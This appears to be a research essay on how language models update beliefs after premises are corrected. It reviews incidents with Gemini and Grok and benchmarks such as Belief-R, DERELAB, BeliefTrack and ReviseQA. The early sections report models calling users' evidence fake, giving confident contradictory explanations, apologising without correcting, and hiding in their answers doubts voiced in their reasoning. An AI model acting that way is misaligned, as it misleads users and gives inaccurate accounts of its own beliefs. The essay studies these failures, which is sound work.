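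Gemini 3 Pro had a longer gap between its knowledge cutoff and its release. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the cutoff as January 2025, and the model came out on November 18, 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. Models also stay in use long after release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and scheduled its retirement for no earlier than October 2026, 16 months later.

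If a developer releases a model seven and a half months after its training data ends, and people use it evenly over the next 16 months, a model whose data ends in January 2025 would be in use from mid-September 2025 to mid-January 2027. Without other evidence, it should put the probability that the current year is 2025 at 22%, 2026 at 75%, 2027 at 3%, and 2024 at almost zero.

However, the model's estimate of its own cutoff may be wrong. Pęzik and colleagues asked models for their cutoffs and often got dates that were much too early. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, but OpenAI had declared July 2024. Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year before the one xAI had declared. But even if Gemini 3 put its cutoff at December 2023, the same calculation gives 28% for 2024 and 72% for 2025.

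Karpathy's statement should have raised that figure further, because people nearly always know what year it is. If a user is 20 times as likely to say "it is 2025" when that is true as when it is false, 72% becomes 98%. A model that knew its real cutoff would go from 22% to 85%, with most of the remaining probability on 2026. These inputs are rough, but no reasonable choice of them would justify near certainty that it was 2024.

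Gemini had some reason to be suspicious, because developers train and test models on invented scenarios and users can forge articles. But forged evidence would only have undercut Karpathy's claim and returned the model to its starting estimate, in which 2025 or a later year was already the most likely. It would not have given the model a reason to believe the year was 2024.

The articles and pictures were also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all came through one person, who could have faked all of them if he had faked one. The search results came from a tool he did not control, so the model was right to give them more weight. Its final belief was correct, but it had been too sure beforehand. Bayes' theorem implies that a reasoner's probability before seeing evidence must equal the probability it expects, on average, to have afterward. A model that is 99% sure it is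 2024 should therefore drop to 1% or lower in no more than about one in a hundred such cases. One reversal that large could be bad luck, but frequent ones would mean that the model's initial confidence was too high.

### Doubts about the date in other conversations

Other users soon described similar behavior. Blair (2025), in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model concluded that it must treat the newsletter "as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was a real model. The system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, so an outdated prompt can't explain these doubts. The model's reply contained only ordinary editing suggestions. When asked, the model often put the chance that it was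 in a simulated environment at 99% or more. It often searched the web to check, and the results often made it more suspicious.

Search had ended the argument with Karpathy, but it didn't always correct a model's assumption about the date. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model found and gave the right name, but its reasoning described the news pages as looking like satire or an alternate reality. A user who saw only the answer would have assumed the model had accepted the date.

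An apology can be just as misleading, because a model can admit a mistake without correcting it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the earlier model noticed that its reasoning called 2025 "far in the future" and blamed the user's system clock. When the user asked what day it thought it was, the model apologized for "a complete error on my part" but then placed April 3, 2025 about a year in the future.

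Google later advised developers using Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model in the same series, to include the sentence "Remember it is 2025 this year" in their instructions for time-sensitive questions. Experiments on other models suggest that such a sentence may change the date a model states more than the tenses it uses. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also inferred it from their grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was". For later years it becomes more likely to write "is" or "will", and the first year for which these forms are more likely than the past tense is the year the model implicitly treats as the present.

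In models trained to follow instructions, both measures came within a year of the end of the training data. The models behaved as though no time had passed since then, although they are only used after that point. Van Adrichem and colleagues then stated a different year in the system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model released in 2026, repeated the stated year every time, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5 27B had the best result for verbs, at 53.3%. In one example, a small model told that it was 2041 answered "2041" but chose its tenses as if it were 2024.

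Some of this resistance is reasonable, since a model has strong evidence that it isn't 1900. The tests covered only fairly small open models, so we can't tell from them whether Gemini 4 would still contradict a user about the year. They do show that a model can repeat a corrected premise when asked and still write as if the old one were true.

### Grok's explanations for its suspension

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered just as confidently about something it probably had no way of knowing. On August 11, 2025, Musk's social network X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened, and Gizmodo (2025) collected three different answers. One was that the account had been suspended over "inappropriate posts" that xAI had since removed. Another was that it had been suspended for stating that Israel and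 the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. The third denied the suspension: "No, it's not true. I'm fully operational and unsuspended on X."

Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the second answer, but AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) also reports that answer, along with other explanations from Grok, including technical bugs and wrong answers that users had flagged. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes a reply in which Grok, much like Gemini, dismissed the evidence as fabricated: "The screenshot is fake". The first two answers in Gizmodo's list could conceivably describe the same posts, but neither is consistent with the denial.

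According to AFP, X gave no official explanation for the suspension. Musk called it "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". If so, Grok's answer to every user should have been "I don't know", perhaps with a few possible reasons. The probabilities of explanations that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100%, so near certainty in all of them could not have been justified.

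Grok gave these answers to different users, and none of the reports follows a user who corrected Grok and then received a new explanation. The answers therefore show unsupported certainty, but not how Grok revises a belief within one conversation. They also show that Grok's apparent confidence depends heavily on how it is measured. Its wording was certain each time, but its answers agreed too rarely to suggest much confidence in any of them, though part of the disagreement may come from users asking in different ways.

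### Explaining a mistake after seeing the answer

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) records what models said after a correction, across 603 sessions. The sessions used three short handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 wrote them. The teenager's answer was the most formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets to ice hockey games. Lee chose these answers because they go against the stereotype that adults write more formally.

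Six models had to match each text to an age and gender and state their confidence from 0 to 100. A model that guessed at random would get a third of the matches right. Lee then revealed the correct labels and asked each model to explain its choices. The table gives accuracy and confidence when Lee presented the texts without background. The last column shows how many explanations, under three versions of the instructions, contained "stereotype" or a related word.

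| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Teenager's text given to an adult | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 68 of 114 |

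DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, yet it produced the most self-critical explanations. It wrote, for example, that it had stereotyped enthusiasm for sports as adolescent. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that how well a model explains its errors does not indicate how well it judges.

The word count is a crude measure, because a model can mention stereotypes without blaming itself, and a model that is usually right has fewer mistakes to explain. The second problem could explain Claude Fable 5's low count but not GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o was wrong about as often as DeepSeek V4 and mentioned stereotypes in only two explanations. Six models and three texts are weak evidence about models in general, but they do show that a model that makes an error most of the time can still explain it well.

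Stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, even though its 64% confidence in the table nearly matches its 63% accuracy. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the link was weak.

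The reveal corrected the models' answers but left them to work out which assumption had misled them. Another part of the experiment comes closer to a premise correction. In some sessions, Lee added a sentence to the instructions asking the model to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. This hint weakens the inference from formal writing to an older writer without revealing who wrote what. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. Claude Fable 5 got all 72 matches right, though it had so little room to improve that the gain could be chance. The three weakest models did not measurably improve, including DeepSeek V4, which could name the stereotype after the reveal. Because the models saw the hint before answering, these results do not show whether they would have lowered their confidence in a guess they had already made.

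Lee did not ask the models to guess again after the reveal. The sessions were separate, so what a model wrote in one could not affect its guesses in another, and DeepSeek's continued errors are not a failure to learn from its own explanations. Lee suggests showing the texts again in a new order within the same session. A model could pass that test by copying the labels it had just seen, so texts by three new writers would be more informative.

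With new texts, a researcher could also check whether the model's confidence falls by a sensible amount. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance that its method of judging age from style is right nine times out of ten, and a 10% chance that the method is no better than guessing. Its confidence in a single match should be 84%. If one match turns out to be wrong, the chance that the method works falls from 90% to 57%, and the model's confidence in the next match should fall to 66%. If the model explains its mistake fluently but states 84% again, its confidence does not reflect its explanation.

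## Logic puzzles in which a premise is changed

Logic puzzles come closest to testing premise correction, because researchers can change a single premise and work out which conclusion is right before and after the change. By comparison, Karpathy's argument with Gemini was unplanned, and Lee's main experiment revealed the right answers without correcting a premise. However, some of the puzzles add a fact instead of correcting one, and for most of them researchers record a model's answer but not its confidence.

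### Belief-R

*Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test based on a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. A model is given two premises, that a woman studies late in the library whenever she has an essay to finish and that she has one now. It should conclude that she will study late. It is then given a third premise, that she will study late if the library stays open. With this premise added, most people say that she may or may not study late, because the library could close. If the third premise is instead that she will study late when she has textbooks to read, most people keep the conclusion, since textbooks are just another reason to go.

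Belief-R has 1,074 questions on which the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 on which it should keep it. The main score averages accuracy on the two groups. The best of about 30 models scored around 50%, but a model that always kept its conclusion would score the same, with 100% on one group and 0% on the other. Many of the smaller models almost always kept their conclusions. Models that withdrew more conclusions also tended to withdraw the ones they should have kept, and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

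The newest of these models were from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The models were also never told that a premise was false. In strict logic, adding a premise can't remove a conclusion that already follows, so the woman still studies late. Since the questions asked what necessarily followed, a model that kept its conclusion was arguably right. Wilie and colleagues instead took the right answers from human annotators and kept only questions on which at least four of five agreed.

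### DeltaLogic

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) uses puzzles from two existing collections, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The model first answers a puzzle with "true", "false" or "uncertain". Dhanda then makes one small edit to the premises, shows the model the edited version and asks the same question again. The edit adds a supporting fact, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, removes a supporting fact, or adds something irrelevant.

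Suppose the premises are that every red box is locked and that box 7 is red, and the question is whether box 7 is locked. The answer is "true". If an edit removes the second premise, the answer becomes "uncertain", because the box may be locked for some other reason. A model that still answers "true" has under-updated, while one that answers "false" has over-updated by treating the loss of a reason as evidence for the opposite. If the edit only adds that box 7 is heavy, the answer should stay "true".

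Dhanda calls a model's failure to change its answer "inertia". Among episodes in which the model's first answer was right and the edit changed the right answer, inertia is the share in which the model repeats its first answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had an initial accuracy of 0.667, a revision accuracy of 0.467 and an inertia of 0.600. Its answer after the edit was right whenever the edit added support, and wrong whenever the edit removed support or defeated the conclusion.

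These figures come from only 30 episodes. The model got 20 of them right at first, so its inertia is calculated from at most 20 episodes, and a single different answer would change it by at least five points. Qwen3-1.7B never answered "uncertain" after an edit, though that is the right answer whenever an edit removes the support. It may have failed those episodes because it tends not to give that answer, rather than because it tends to keep its earlier one. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" after every edit, so it got all of those episodes right without showing any skill at revision.

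Dhanda also did not give the models the edited puzzles in a fresh conversation, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the earlier answer and how much from the edited puzzles being harder.

On a separate set of 20 episodes, Qwen3-4B did about as badly as Qwen3-1.7B, with an inertia of 0.600. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, fell only from 0.950 to 0.850, and its inertia was 0.200. It got two thirds of the support-removal episodes right, while Qwen3-4B got none. Model size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, though such small samples can't rule much out.

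### DERELAB

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested revision on a much larger scale. Their program generates puzzles about invented things with names like "kitylu" and "deraw", so that models can't answer from memory, and it computes the right answer after each new fact. The main test has 18,390 questions across 900 conversations. They ran it on nine models, including GPT-5.1, and tested one of the nine both with and without extended reasoning.

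The puzzles use rules that hold in general but allow exceptions. In the inheritance puzzles, each kind of thing has the properties of the broader kinds it belongs to, unless a more specific fact overrides them. Suppose kitylus are a kind of zibber, zibbers are a kind of atool, atools are a kind of deraw, and deraws are made of titanium. Then kitylus are made of titanium. If the model later learns that atools are not made of titanium, the correct conclusion becomes that kitylus are not either, because the fact about atools is more specific than the fact about deraws.

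If it next learns that zibbers are made of titanium, the answer is "yes" again, because zibbers are closer still. This is called reinstatement, in which a defeated conclusion becomes right again because a new fact overrides the one that defeated it. Facts about other kinds of atool should never change the answer.

The default puzzles chain several general rules together and then introduce exceptions. Some include two experts, one more reliable than the other. If the less reliable expert disputes one of the rules, the conclusion no longer holds. It holds again if the more reliable expert contradicts the objection or supplies another rule that makes the disputed one unnecessary. If the more reliable expert spoke first, a later objection from the other should not change the conclusion.

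#### The bias gap

Sadhu and colleagues looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes more readily than evidence against it. They took the questions that followed a "yes" from the model, whether or not that "yes" was right, and compared its accuracy after supporting and after defeating evidence:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence

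| Model | Accuracy after supporting evidence (default puzzles) | Accuracy after defeating evidence (default puzzles) | Bias gap (default) | Bias gap (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 0.597 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
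| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.082 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.007 | 0.307 |

On the default puzzles, GPT-5.1 almost never changed a "yes" to the correct "no". General ability doesn't explain this, since the much smaller Gemma-4-12B did so 87% of the time. The instructions required every model to reply with a single word, which left no room for reasoning in the reply. When Sadhu and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its gap on the default puzzles nearly disappeared. But reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 0.668 on the default puzzles, compared with 0.003 on the inheritance puzzles.

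The gap may measure something broader than confirmation bias. A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap close to 1, and so would one that repeated its last answer. Distinguishing these behaviors from confirmation bias would also require the cases in which the model had said "no" and the new evidence supported the conclusion, which Sadhu and colleagues leave out of the comparison.

Reinstatement makes this problem worse. Suppose the right answers to three successive questions are "yes", "no" and "yes", and a model answers "yes" each time. It misses the defeat but still gets credit for handling the reinstatement correctly. A model that correctly switched to "no" can't get that credit by repeating its last answer.

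#### Seeing that a conclusion is weaker and keeping it

In the default puzzles, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B usually identified when a new fact weakened their conclusion, but kept the conclusion anyway. Each update came with a second question, which asked whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakening" for 95.4% of the defeating facts that followed a "yes", but changed its conclusion correctly for only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

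The models had always answered the question about the conclusion first, so Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six of them. Gemma-4-31B then recognized only 26.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B recognized 41.4%, down from 80.3%. Much of their apparent ability to recognize these facts had therefore depended on answering the other question first. The failure to revise remained, with Qwen3-32B's bias gap growing from 0.670 to 0.816 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had shown no gap on the default puzzles, now having one of 0.259. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the clearest cases of recognizing defeating facts without revising the conclusion, were not among the six, so we don't know whether their recognition would also drop if the order were reversed.

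### BeliefTrack

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, in which a model has to list every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. In one task, the model works out a hidden rule about number triples from examples marked "yes" or "no". In the other, it finds the single fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings. A program computes the correct list after each message.

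The benchmark tests whether a model keeps its list unchanged when new evidence is redundant, updates the list after a correction, and ignores remarks that aren't evidence, such as a user's claim to be certain of a particular rule. Only the second test corrects a premise. The remarks in the third push the model toward or away from an answer, like the challenges in most other studies.

In one of the circuit cases, no current flows through resistor 4. That fits a dead battery, an open switch, a break in resistor 3 or a break in resistor 4. The next reading shows no voltage across resistor 4, which rules out a break there, because a broken resistor 4 would show a voltage. The user then retracts that reading and gives one that does show a voltage. That leaves only a break in resistor 4, but the model answered that resistor 3 was broken, which fits the retracted reading and contradicts the new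 one. The model had also misread the reference table in its reasoning, so its reliance on the old reading wasn't the only cause of the error.

The table shows failure rates for the small model Qwen3.5-9B before and after three attempts to improve it. The first figure in each cell is for the number rules and the second is for the circuits.

| Version of the model | Failed to hold | Failed to update | Failed to ignore |
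|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.0% / 43.2% | 60.0% / 62.7% | 83.7% / 95.4% |
| With added instructions | 49.0% / 47.4% | 69.0% / 63.5% | 81.4% / 81.4% |
| Trained on number rules | 6.0% / 20.0% | 8.0% / 21.4% | 18.6% / 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% / 12.1% | 34.0% / 15.9% | 41.9% / 16.3% |

Xu and colleagues ran each item three times and counted it as a failure if the model went wrong even once. An update failure rate of 60% could mean that the model failed on as few as 20% of its attempts. They also counted a list as wrong if it had one extra hypothesis. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still had an error rate of 20.0% in a pilot study of 135 number-rule items that included irrelevant remarks. In the untrained models, update failures became more common when more messages came between the faulty evidence and its correction.

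The added instructions told the model to discard evidence that had been corrected and reconsider hypotheses it had previously ruled out, which is what the update test requires. The failure rate on updates still rose slightly, so the instructions were evidently not enough to make the model follow this procedure.

Xu and colleagues got much better results by training the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The reward was the number of hypotheses that the model's list shared with the correct list, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the right answer was a break in resistor 4 and the model listed resistors 3 and 4, the reward would be one half. Training on one task also improved performance on the other, and the model learned to ignore irrelevant remarks without seeing any in training. Its scores on two general tests, of school mathematics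 and broad knowledge, hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They computed the average difference between the trained and untrained models' hidden states and added it to the untrained model's hidden states. On selected items that only the trained model had answered correctly, this reduced update failures by 92.3% for number rules and 23.5% for circuits. The circuit figure is more reliable, because the number-rule result comes from the same items they used to choose the settings.

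The training used puzzles in which the evidence determines exactly which hypotheses remain possible. In ordinary conversation, a user's remark may be weak evidence rather than noise. Xu and colleagues warn that a model may ignore legitimate feedback if it filters out too much.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Even a model that gives the right answer after every change may have the wrong confidence. When the programmer withdraws the log line but the memory chart remains, the probability of a leak should fall from 94% to 73%. If the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown", a model that stays at 94% may well give the same answer as one that drops to 73%. If "yes" means more likely than not, a model that goes from 51% to 49% changes its answer even though its confidence has barely changed.

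An answer of "unknown" is just as uninformative. It fits a 40% probability of a leak, which is what the probability should be without either the line or the chart, but a model might also give the same answer at 15% or 60%. Counting correct "unknowns" would therefore not distinguish a model that returned to the right probability from one that dropped too far.

In DERELAB, the answer "no" also does not distinguish rebutting from undercutting. The question is whether the information supports the conclusion, so "no" can mean either that the conclusion is false or that it has lost its support. To break a chain of rules, the program randomly states either that an object lacks a property or that it is an exception to the rule. If heavy blocks are usually on the table and one block is an exception, that block could still be on the table. A model that answers "unknown" for this reason is marked wrong.

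Degrees of confidence could also explain why some models labeled an update as weakening but kept their conclusion. If a model's confidence fell from 90% to 60%, it could label the new fact as weakening and still answer "yes" without contradicting itself. That answer would be wrong under DERELAB's rules, where the new fact defeats the conclusion outright, but the model would have updated too little rather than ignored the evidence. The one-word answers don't show which happened.

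Sadhu and colleagues also recorded the probabilities that models assigned to each possible answer in the inheritance puzzles with branching categories. Several models became less confident in the right answer as the number of steps between a relevant new fact and the question grew. Gemma-4-31B's confidence fell by about six percentage points per step, while GPT-5.1 showed no such drop. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities changed less after relevant facts than after irrelevant ones.

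These figures still can't show whether a model's confidence falls by the right amount. The rules determine each answer, so an ideal model would be certain of it regardless of the number of steps. A test for a drop from 94% to 73% would need puzzles whose premises make a conclusion more likely without proving it.

BeliefTrack's lists come a little closer to measuring confidence. If the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, a list of three gives each a probability of one third. If the user in the circuit example had withdrawn the voltage reading without replacing it, the list should have grown from three faults to four, and the probability of each of the original three should have fallen from one third to one quarter. The benchmark does not test this case because its corrections always include new evidence.

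### Recording which statements depend on which

Revision over several turns is the subject of Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, in *ReviseQA*, a benchmark that retracts and adds information during a conversation. It has 930 scenarios, each with seven successive edits, and asks about the same conclusion after every edit. (Another benchmark, *AGM-Bench*, checks directly whether models obey the AGM postulates for revising beliefs.)

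*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses ReviseQA to test a modern relative of Doyle's truth maintenance system. A language model reads each message and labels it as, for example, an observation, a hypothesis or a retraction. An ordinary program then records what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links from it to find every claim that depended on it, directly or through other claims.

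He and colleagues illustrate this with an example of engineers investigating an outage. The engineers see errors about expired login tokens and infer that a bug is causing users' browsers to retry repeatedly. They then infer that the retries have overloaded a shared database, and that the overload explains why payments are failing. If the token errors turn out to be a mistake, all three inferences lose support, though only the first rests directly on the errors. In 64 test cases from another benchmark, checking only direct dependents found the complete set of affected claims in 13 cases, while following the whole chain found it in all 64.

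On ReviseQA, the system gives the answering model only the current premises that the conclusion depends on. He and colleagues compared this with giving the model the full text, and with retrieval, which selects the statements most relevant to the question. The table shows how often each model answered correctly after both of the first two edits, and after all seven.

| Model | Full text (two / seven edits) | Retrieval (two / seven edits) | Dependency record (two / seven edits) |
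|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% / 0.8% | 35.6% / 14.9% | 54.4% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.2% / 1.0% | 38.8% / 16.8% | 57.4% / 23.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% / 4.5% | 51.2% / 28.3% | 61.2% / 31.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.7% / 1.5% | 41.6% / 12.3% | 51.1% / 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% / 16.1% | 50.8% / 24.2% | 62.8% / 34.8% |

The small Qwen2.5-7B did better with the dependency record than GPT-4o did with the full text, so many errors on ReviseQA seem to come from losing track of which premises still apply. Other errors remain, since even with the record GPT-4o got all seven edits right in only 34.8% of the scenarios. That measure is demanding, though. If its errors were independent, GPT-4o would be right on about 86% of individual edits with the record, compared with 77% with the full text.

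The results in the table used the benchmark's own structured list of edits. When GPT-4o instead extracted the edits from ordinary text, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. All five models are old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may gain less.

The record contains no probabilities, and its rule for extra evidence can be too strict. The system adds new supporting evidence to a claim's list of support, and treats the claim as grounded only if everything on that list still holds. In the programmer's case, the list for the memory leak would include both the log line and the chart. If the log line were withdrawn, the system would flag the diagnosis as ungrounded, whereas Doyle's system would have kept it.

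## Statements that keep their influence after being corrected

Like language models, people keep using information after learning that it was false. Psychologists have documented this since the 1970s.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. They told each participant she had done well or badly, regardless of her actual performance, and later explained that they had assigned the feedback at random. Random feedback is no evidence of ability, so participants should have gone back to their earlier opinion of themselves. But the feedback still affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

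The two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. In the second, observers who watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participants, so pride can't be the whole cause. Ross and colleagues suggest that biased explanations may contribute to the effect. A student who believes she did well might remember that her friends confide in her, and that memory still seems to count in her favor after the feedback is withdrawn. A longer debriefing, which also described this tendency to keep impressions, usually removed participants' false beliefs about themselves.

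### The warehouse fire

Psychologists call a similar finding about news and stories the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, had 61 students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire that seemed to have started in a closet. Two groups read in the fifth message that the closet had contained oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and one of these groups later read that the closet had actually been empty. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold paint and gas cylinders.

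The students then answered ten questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who never saw a correction gave an average of 3.88 answers that pointed to the paint and gas. Those who saw one gave 3.40, and those who read about the store gave 1.13. The correction therefore removed only about 17% of the false report's effect, and even that reduction could be due to chance. Most students who received the correction had noticed it, since 80% of them could recall it.

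Doubts about the correction could justify some of this, since the same police investigator sent both reports about the closet. But if the number of answers rises in proportion to belief in the first report, an average of 3.40 is justified only if readers thought the correction had about a 17% chance of being true.

When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what had caused the fire, only 13% of the 61 students named the paint and gas, although about 65% had mentioned them somewhere without disputing them. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the year language models stated and the tenses they used.

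A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether supplying another cause helps. Some students read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

| What the students read | Answers pointing to paint and gas | Answers pointing to arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
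| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

A correction on its own made almost no difference, but adding signs of arson made it work much better. Johnson and Seifert argue that a bare correction leaves the story without a cause, so readers fall back on the old one. Even without a correction, the rags would have made the paint a less likely cause, so part of the improvement comes from the new evidence. In the programmer's case, the expired certificate also supplied a cause, but there was no equivalent of the rags.

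### How much a correction leaves behind

These students kept nearly all of the false report's influence, but later research has usually found that less remains. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The correlation between having received the misinformation and still being influenced by it after a correction had a magnitude of only 0.05, where zero would mean no remaining influence. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

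Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if the false information came from a credible source, if people heard it several times, or if the correction came late. They work better when they come from whoever spread the false information. The programmer who withdraws a log line is also the one who supplied it, so the correction should work better, unless the line has already come up repeatedly during a long troubleshooting session.

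Researchers disagree about how well corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered critics of their meta-analysis, which combined studies of belief perseverance, continued influence and several other kinds of correction. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they explain in detail why the information was wrong.

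Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, 312 of 366 people moved toward a false report by at least 0.2 points on an opinion scale. After a retraction, 251 of them were still at least 0.2 points from where they had started. This way of counting can make a retraction look less effective than it was, because someone who moved by a full point and then came back to 0.2 counts the same as someone who never moved back. To find out how much influence a correction removes, researchers have to compare the size of the shift before and after it.

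### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured this leftover influence in language models. Most of the experiments use sentences that readers at first misread, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Until the word "ran", the deer seems to be what the man hunted. After such a sentence, models were more likely to give the verb in the next sentence an object, as if the abandoned reading still applied. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

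A smaller experiment used plain statements and corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding then had the model continue the words "To confirm, the meeting is on" and compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday". The 200 items came from ten templates on topics such as start times, cities of residence and favorite colors.

A model might favor "Thursday" just because the word had recently appeared. Ding therefore used a control text that replaced the false statement with "The dinner is on Thursday", so that the model saw the same day without any claim that the meeting was on it. The store across the street served the same purpose in the warehouse experiment. The old value's pull is the difference between the two texts:

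pull = log(P(Thursday) / P(Monday)) after the corrected statement − log(P(Thursday) / P(Monday)) after the control

The pull is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. One nat multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72. In eight of nine models, the old value had a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats, so the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as after the control.

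A model can show a strong pull and still give the right day. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the nine models, the pull was 1.88 nats, which multiplies the odds of "Thursday" by 6.6. If those odds were 1 to 100 after the control, the pull would raise the probability of "Thursday" from about 1% to 6%, and the model would still nearly always answer "Monday". If they were 1 to 5, the probability would rise from 17% to 57%, and the model would usually give the wrong day. A pull relative to a control therefore doesn't establish Ding's claim that eight of the nine models "still prefer" the old value.

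A pull does not always mean that the model has made a mistake. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the correction is itself wrong. After the control text, the model should spread that 3% evenly over the six other days, giving each 0.5%. If someone had earlier said that the meeting was on Thursday, nearly all of the 3% should go to Thursday. Thursday's odds relative to Monday would then be about six times as high, a pull of about 1.8 nats, even though its probability would be only about 3%. To judge whether a model under-updates, we therefore need to look at the probabilities themselves as well as the pull.

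Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the exception, with a pull of −2.23 nats. The correction made the old value about nine times less likely, relative to the new one, than it was after the control. This could be reasonable too, since the correction implies that the meeting is not on Thursday and the control text does not. The same model before instruction training, Qwen2.5-7B, had a pull of 1.35 nats in the usual direction, so the training may have reversed it. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had instruction training, and its pull was 1.79 nats.

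### How the old value reaches the answer

A correction can't change what a language model has already computed. The model processes text from left to right, computing internal states for each token, and each new token can draw on the states of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. If a text says a meeting is on Thursday and then corrects the day to Monday, the states for "Thursday" stay the same. The correction only adds new states, which can record the new day.

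The old value can then influence the answer directly, through the original statement, or indirectly, through later text. Even the correcting sentence can pass on "Thursday", because the model computed that sentence's states with the original statement in its context.

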